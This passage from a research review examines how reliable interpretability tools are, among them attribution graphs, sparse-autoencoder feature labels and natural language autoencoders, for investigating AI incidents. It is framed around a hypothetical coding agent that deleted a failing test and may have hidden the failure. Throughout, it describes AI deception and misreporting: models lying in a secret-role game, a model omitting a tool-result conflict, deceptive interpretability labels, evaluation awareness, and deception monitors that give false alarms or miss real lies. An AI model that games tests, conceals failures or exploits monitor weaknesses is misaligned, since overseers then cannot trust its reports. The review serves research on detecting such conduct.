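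The choice of transcoder can change the explanation. The 2026 paper examined why Gemma 2 2B correctly continues the text of a common software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while separate transcoders for each layer suggested general grammatical knowledge with some memorisation. Nobody knows which account is right. The same ambiguity would matter if an agent had typed a destructive command, because investigators would need to know whether it had reproduced a memorised snippet or worked the command out.

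*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so benchmarks for checking graphs often use models built to follow a known program. Scores can mislead even when the correct circuit is known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that researchers usually score a candidate circuit while replacing signals from the rest of the network, so a circuit can score well because it suits the replacements.

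Goodfire tested attribution graphs on a mechanism that earlier researchers had partly worked out in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to predict a later year, and certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The attribution graph contained relevant features, which Goodfire counts as support for the method, but several of them didn't adjust to the starting year as the neurons do. One of the most influential promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Someone who labelled this feature "later than the starting year" from the 1711 graph would have been wrong about 1790.

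### Graphs as hypotheses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use their graphs to form hypotheses about the original model, which they then test by intervening in it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the result.

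Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically, ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how later features changed. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed activations better. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about the next step than about the long chains an incident report usually needs.

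Some of the confirmations are automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues alter a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Only later effects can contradict it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also typically chose the layer that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

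*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the intervention only reduces the problem. The Sacramento result is nevertheless good evidence that the original model uses something like a representation of the state, but weaker evidence for the particular path in the graph, because an intervention can succeed even if that path is wrong.

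The published examples are also the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures came from error nodes. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Other failures came from freezing attention. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter "B" from the correct option but not how it recognised that option as correct. For the coding agent, a graph might likewise show that information from the note contributed to the deletion without showing why the model attended to the note.

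A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, and these can be the ones that matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name, so a false answer may depend on a feature that was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An investigator who suspects that an agent failed to refuse would similarly need to compare that run with one in which it refused.

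## Do the labels given to features describe them correctly?

The nodes of an attribution graph and the entries in an SAE's feature list are only numbers until somebody labels them. In the coding agent example, the investigators suspected concealment because of one feature's English label. An SAE can have millions of features, so language models write most of the labels, and people check only a small sample.

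### How features get their labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the basic method for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. They collected the text excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked GPT-4 to describe what the excerpts had in common. They then gave GPT-4 only this description and had it guess how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a set of test excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

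score = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

Researchers soon applied the method to SAE features, and it became cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

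Newer pipelines usually replace the guessed activations with simpler tests. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two that use a language model as judge. In detection scoring, the judge reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. A label that scores well on detection and badly on fuzzing probably captures the topic but misses a pattern in the wording.

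Kim and colleagues worry that language models both write the labels and grade them, with no correct answer to compare against. Their remedy is to have three models label each feature independently and to send doubtful cases to a person, but they concede that the models may agree because they share a bias. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models can write deliberately misleading labels that still score well.

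### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they wrote sentences containing words it covered, and they searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the words its label covered (the label's precision). One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The label covered an average of 50% of the words that activated the neuron (its recall), and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Among these 300 labels, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

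The scores were so uninformative because GPT-4 had been graded on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001" that activates only on "2000". Half of the label is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

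The opposite mistake is just as easy to miss. If a feature activates strongly on one kind of text and weakly on another, a labeller who sees only the strongest examples will never learn about the second kind. Many pipelines now sample from the whole range of strengths. Delisle and Tan, for instance, showed their labelling models up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. They also tested the labels on harder negatives, passages where the feature was inactive but one with a similar direction was active. (Which texts the pipeline samples from also matters, and so does the comparison with random networks, whose features can get similar scores.)

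An accurate label may still fail to distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, some of which had notes restricting them to algebra or scientific text. Some of this overlap is harmless, since both models can have a feature for plural nouns. But a detection score can't reveal the overlap, because the label predicts all of these features about equally well. McCann suggests testing whether a label helps a judge tell passages that activate one feature from passages that activate only its closest neighbour. A label that fits both would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

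### What a feature does after it activates

A label written from activating text describes a feature's input. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help them count sentences, and "full stops" would be a good label either way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates claims about what activates a feature from claims about what it contributes to the output, and calls for different tests of each.

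Huang and colleagues ran a test of the second kind using activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. If a group of neurons encodes the year, then replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tested numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing the neurons whose labels matched the concept and had the highest scores. Patching these neurons had about as much effect as patching randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where the labelled neurons had somewhat more effect.

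Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. The layers therefore did contain neurons that mattered to the task, but the labels were a poor way to find them. These results are for neurons, which often respond to several concepts, and for a labelling model from 2023, so the error rates don't carry over to today's SAE features. However, SAE features still have a gap between what activates a feature and what effect it has.

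### Features that split and features that go missing

Larger dictionaries often divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B has one feature that activates on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L". Splitting does little harm when the division is this clear.

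Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activates on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 activates on "short" instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. Because 1085 activates about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, it supplies roughly the same amount of that signal. Ablating 1085 damaged the model's ability to give the first letter of "short", but ablating it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

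The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for the token "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE can rebuild the activation with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions, with strength √2, or about 1.41. Both options have zero error, but the second has a lower penalty. The SAE can combine directions this way whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S.

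Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and warn that it makes features unreliable for tracking things like deceptive behaviour. In the coding agent's case, a "deleting files" feature could be inactive on the command the agent used because that command has its own feature. Investigators who searched for the general label would find nothing, and ablating the general feature would change nothing, even though the model represented the deletion.

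### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked feature labels for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by hand. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels described their features well. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

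A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin, but it wrote "casket" when this feature was strongly suppressed. This result fits the feature's activations but not its label. Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco activated on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

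In other cases the label named the right topic but was wrong about when the feature activates. The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. It activated after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Similar labels did not help in choosing between features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, and the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. The intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they activated differently on the same text and had different effects when used for steering. Steering could also produce a result that didn't match the label. Slightly boosting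 a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger boost changed it to tennis.

Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are illustrative, not representative, so we can't use them to estimate what share of labels is wrong. But the examples do show that finding a bad label takes little effort. An investigator who tested the suspicious feature on twenty sentences of their own, including some that used the right word in the wrong sense, would have caught the coffin problem in a few minutes.

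### When one word changes the reading

Feature lists can also change a great deal after a tiny change to the text. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. Their texts were harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art or science. For each text, a search algorithm replaced or added a single token to change the SAE's reading as much as possible. The researchers compared the k most active features before and after:

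overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k

On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one token typically reduced the overlap with the original reading to between 20% and 30%. The algorithm could also push a reading towards that of an unrelated text. Changing "commit" to "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on insider trading raised its overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%. In attacks on single features, the algorithm could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, with a success rate of about 90% for switching them off. It consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, many of which probably never activate.

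The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to activations, to recognise each dataset's main concept, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several cases no more often. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely reflected the odd token. These results are good evidence that the broad concept survived, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. A probe for harmfulness measures only one direction in the activations, and the team didn't measure the effect on the models' output in general, so some of the changes the SAEs picked up may have been real changes in the model.

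Most investigators aren't facing an attacker, so a milder test is more relevant to them. Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, and the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%. None of the features they were watching switched on or off, which suggests that most of the turnover was among weakly active features. Rewording may therefore undermine an explanation that relies on those, but it should not affect one based on the few most active features. The results for deliberate attacks also apply when an incident involves text written by strangers, such as emails or web pages that an agent has read.

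### What a "deception" feature would prove

Suppose a company monitors an AI assistant with a feature labelled "deception", and the feature also activates on fiction and role-play, where characters lie to each other. The company looks at 10,000 responses. The rates below are assumptions.

| Type of response | Number | Share that activates the feature | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives the user | 100 | 80% | 80 |
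| Fiction or role-play | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Everything else | 8,900 | 1% | 89 |

The feature activates on 669 responses, and 80 of them are deceptive:

P(deception | active) = 80 / (80 + 500 + 89) ≈ 12%

So about seven out of eight alarms are false, even though the feature catches most of the deception. If the company first removes all fiction and role-play, the share of alarms that are correct rises to 80/169, or about 47%. The remaining 89 false alarms come from the 8,900 ordinary responses, even though the feature flags only 1% of them.

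The assumed 80% may be too high. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put language models in a game where a player with a secret role does best by lying about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. When the researchers examined such lies with Gemma Scope, features with labels like "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples, and only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. They call the findings preliminary, and they tried some models only a few times. The result is plausible, though, because a feature labelled from text about deception needn't activate when a model deceives someone without mentioning deception. If the feature in the table caught only 5% of deceptive responses, a response that activated it would have a 0.8% chance of being deceptive, slightly less than the 1% chance for a response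 picked at random.

An incident investigator starts from a different position, because the transcript is already suspicious. Suppose the coding agent's investigators think it equally likely that the agent hid its failure and that it made an honest mistake. The odds after seeing the feature activate are:

odds of deception = (prior odds) × P(active | deception) / P(active | honest mistake)

If the feature activates in 80% of cases of deception and 1% of honest mistakes, the odds of deception are 80 to 1. But a transcript full of failing tests and deleted files may activate the feature whatever the agent intended. If honest mistakes of this kind activate it 40% of the time, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the agent wasn't deceiving anyone. The investigators can't tell from the label which figure is right. They would have to measure how often the feature activates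 on transcripts in which an agent deleted a test by honest mistake.

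## Can explanations written in English from a model's activations be believed?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation from the coding agent into a few short paragraphs of English, without needing separate feature labels. The text might include "the model is hiding that it deleted the test". It is much easier to read than a feature list, but many of its specific claims are false, and the claims that matter most in an incident are the hardest to check.

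### How an NLA learns to describe activations

The two language models in an NLA, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and insert the activation h at a point where the model would normally receive a word. The verbaliser then writes a text z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and outputs a guess ĥ. With every activation scaled to length 1, training minimises the average of:

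‖h − ĥ‖²

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never encountered an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. These summaries were guesses, because Claude saw the text but not the activations. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

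In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser wrote new texts, and training made those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty kept the writing close to the style of the summaries. For three Claude models, this stage raised the variance explained to between 60 and 80%.

### Why a false text can score well

This objective does not require z to be true. If h and ĥ both have length 1, the error is 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ). Suppose the text "the model is tidying up old files" gives a cosine similarity of 0.90, and "the model is hiding a deletion" gives 0.89. The errors are 0.20 and 0.22, so training favours the first text even if the second is true.

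*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of an explanation that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The claim about softening bad news, which an investigator would care about more, could then be wrong without making the reconstruction worse.

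The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach for a text z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the verbaliser describes with z. If activations point north, south, east or west with equal probability, the text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, the same as with no text.

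Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its explanations are false. They trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and one on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although a Claude judge rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims as implausible. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67%.

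### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was true, and rated how specific it was. For example, given a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

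The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition therefore helps to separate true claims from false ones, but the same verbaliser writes all ten explanations from closely related activations, so it can also repeat a mistake.

They also tried using the reconstructor as a check, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much its error grew. On average, the error grew more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the subject than unrelated ones. The results were too noisy to establish whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have gradually fallen if training rewards true claims more.

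In smaller models, confabulation got worse with training. The share of plausible claims from Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and also found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The explanations contain a lot of real information mixed with invented detail. For example, when a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

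Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the same gap with a released NLA's reconstructor as the judge. It preferred the explanation of the right activation to explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim made false, it preferred the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. (Denamganaï treated the NLA's own text as true. Any errors already in it would pull the score towards 50%.)

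All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the transcript. They don't give an error rate for claims about what the model believed or intended.

### Russian replies and a wrong tool result

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt whose only obvious link to Russian was the word "vodka". The NLA text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the NLA text from five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

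The model seemed to focus heavily on working out the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence because the data exist independently of the NLA. Retraining without these examples would test the cause more directly.

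In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately. At the token where it gave this answer, the NLA text referred to deception and an error. An investigator who read only that token could easily have concluded that the model was lying about the tool.

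The researchers also read the explanations for earlier tokens. These didn't mention deception, but suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and was returning to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and its final answer depended more on that earlier result than on the tool's output. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch when it answered, and had not planned to deceive anyone.

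The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show why the model left the mismatch out of its reply. The argument against a plan to deceive relies partly on what is missing from the earlier NLA text. That absence is weak evidence, because NLAs can miss things. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the suspicion didn't appear in the NLA text for neighbouring tokens.

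### Changing one claim at a time

In July 2026, Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined whether an NLA's score depends on its specific claims. The test replaces one claim c in an explanation z with a false alternative and measures the change in reconstruction:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

r is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than that of an unrelated activation. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold.

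The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The score seems to depend on the text's general meaning, since paraphrasing the whole text left it at 0.75, while masking the content words cut it to 0.04. The 2% is a lower bound because the method used to check grounding detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A crude correction for this would raise the figure to about 7%. Many details also seemed to be missing from the activation, in which case no verbaliser could have read them there.

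Dingeto found a different failure in very small models trained on template stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation put her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94 for reconstruction, and changing "market" to another place lowered the score. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, so false words carried information that only this reconstructor could use. Most of the effect disappeared with an independently trained reconstructor. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, but there is little sign of them in larger NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and Denamganaï's rewording test also found no private code.

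Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims didn't help, because it learned to rearrange sentences in ways that raised the score. Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study instead:

loss = (error in predicting text) + w × (error in predicting chosen content from the activation)

The second term, with weight w, trains the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a simple linear probe can read. In the small story models, new NLAs then reported this content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a larger but still small model, 44% of the words the NLA reported were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe worked better than the NLA text, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3%.

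RECAP would be of limited use to an incident investigator. A company must choose the content in advance and keep training for it, because the effect largely fades within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. In Pythia, the chosen content was whether certain words had appeared in the recent text, which is far simpler than whether a model intends to deceive. The model may also store the content without using it, since altering the activation that held it barely changed the model's behaviour.

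Another approach is to reward true statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model score the verbaliser's claims against the text. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one supervised throughout gave only a "likely university setting". The scoring model ignored claims about the verbalised model's inner state because it could not check them.

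### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) tested oracles on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle could reveal both the model's goal and the word, "tree", from the activations. Unlike an NLA, an oracle is trained on questions with known answers and needs a specific question from an investigator.

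If investigators ask an oracle whether the coding agent was hiding its failure, its answer may come from the wording of the question rather than from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. An NLA is not asked a question, so a reference to concealment in its output is somewhat better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle.

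Repeated sampling can filter out many wrong answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that single answers in a secret-word test were correct 46.6% of the time. Sampling ten answers per item and keeping only the items where at least eight agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items met that threshold.

### Can an NLA reveal what a model believes?

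The best evidence that NLAs can reveal more than the transcript comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Because nobody can observe this awareness directly, the researchers checked the measure by changing conditions that should affect it. The measure rose or fell as predicted when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. Making test prompts more realistic never raised it and tended to lower it.

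*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The researchers partly addressed this by including real conversations flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests. Measured awareness stayed low in those conversations too. The measure therefore seems useful for comparing tests with real use, but it doesn't show that the model holds the belief the text describes.

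Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means, as in the Russian case. NLAs have helped suggest hypotheses on an auditing benchmark, and Anthropic also used them to study its 2026 cyber incidents. Critics reply that investigators most need independent tests when they are looking for hidden motives, and that such tests are least available in those cases.

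NLA text also rarely states a cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a model's transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent predicted the effects of such edits no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The NLA text usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the coding agent, NLA text might similarly mention both the note about the unreliable test and the deletion without stating whether the note led to the deletion.

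## Does the choice of prompts and data decide which mechanism is found?

To find out whether the note about the unreliable test led the coding agent to delete the test, investigators would compare the incident with a run in which they changed something. The change they choose largely determines which component they find. They also choose which incidents to study and which texts to use to interpret a feature. Each choice can lead to a different explanation of the same model.

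### Two contrasts, two causes

Activation patching can detect only components that differ between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that represent the language.

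Suppose two components matter in the coding agent. U is 1 if the agent has read that the test is unreliable, and G is 1 if its instructions demand a passing test. Otherwise they are 0. The model's score for "delete" minus its score for "edit" is:

D = 4 × U × G − 2

In the incident both components are 1, so D is 2 and the agent deletes the test. One team builds its contrast prompt by replacing the note with a neutral one. Another team keeps the note but changes the instruction from "make the test pass" to "tell me why the test fails". Each team then copies one component at a time from its contrast run into the incident run and records how far D falls:

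| Contrast prompt | U and G in the contrast run | Effect of patching U | Effect of patching G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Different instruction | 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first team reports that the agent deleted the test because it had read that the test was unreliable, and recommends checking the notes that agents read. The second team blames the demand for a passing test and recommends changing the instructions. Both teams chose reasonable contrasts and measured correctly, but neither learns that the component the other team found mattered just as much. A contrast that changed both the note and the instruction would have revealed both components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring, because these show what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming the result.

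Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that their results on multiple-choice questions depended on the contrast prompt. They made one kind of contrast prompt by moving the correct option's letter and another by moving its content. They then took the activation that followed each option in the original prompt and copied it into the run on the contrast prompt, matching options by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B, this restored 94% of the original answer's score with the first contrast and 18% with the second. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72% and 91%, so which contrast restored more of the score depended on the model.

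A contrast prompt can also change more than the investigators intend. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a researcher can change a patient's gender in a prompt by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender, and the model may react to the wording as well as to the gender. Likewise, replacing the note changes its length and vocabulary along with its message. Investigators can partly control for this by writing several neutral notes and checking that they give the same result.

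Some researchers avoid writing a contrast prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL stood out as the place where the model recalls facts when they used noise, but this peak was two to five times weaker with word swaps. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps because noise may disrupt the model's normal processing, though they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

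### One neuron, several meanings

The texts that researchers use to interpret a neuron or feature can change its apparent meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

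Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from the website Quora. In Wikipedia passages, its strongest examples were events introduced by a date, such as a wartime air battle. In novels, they were sentences like one about a character pulling a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had a clear and consistent label for the neuron. The neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

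Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences chosen using neurons, and in 82% of those chosen using random directions in activation space. Some of these patterns may be chance, since both annotators also saw one in 14% of the sets chosen at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the higher rates partly by geometry. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest in any direction often share a topic. A shared topic therefore doesn't show that the direction represents that topic.

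*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word and draws examples from varied text. It concedes that a neuron might still activate most strongly in only one kind of text. The figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to SAE features, but investigators who want to know what a "concealment" feature means in a coding agent should still look at the feature's strongest examples in agent transcripts as well as in general web text.

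### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Replacement models and other simplifications also depend on the data that researchers use to build and test them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified how one attention layer chooses where to attend by keeping only the directions with the most variation on a sample of training data.

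The simplified model used just four directions and made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. It often differed from the original on new arrangements, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Another simplification, which forced the layer to attend to a single token, matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would have expected fewer mistakes than the original makes.

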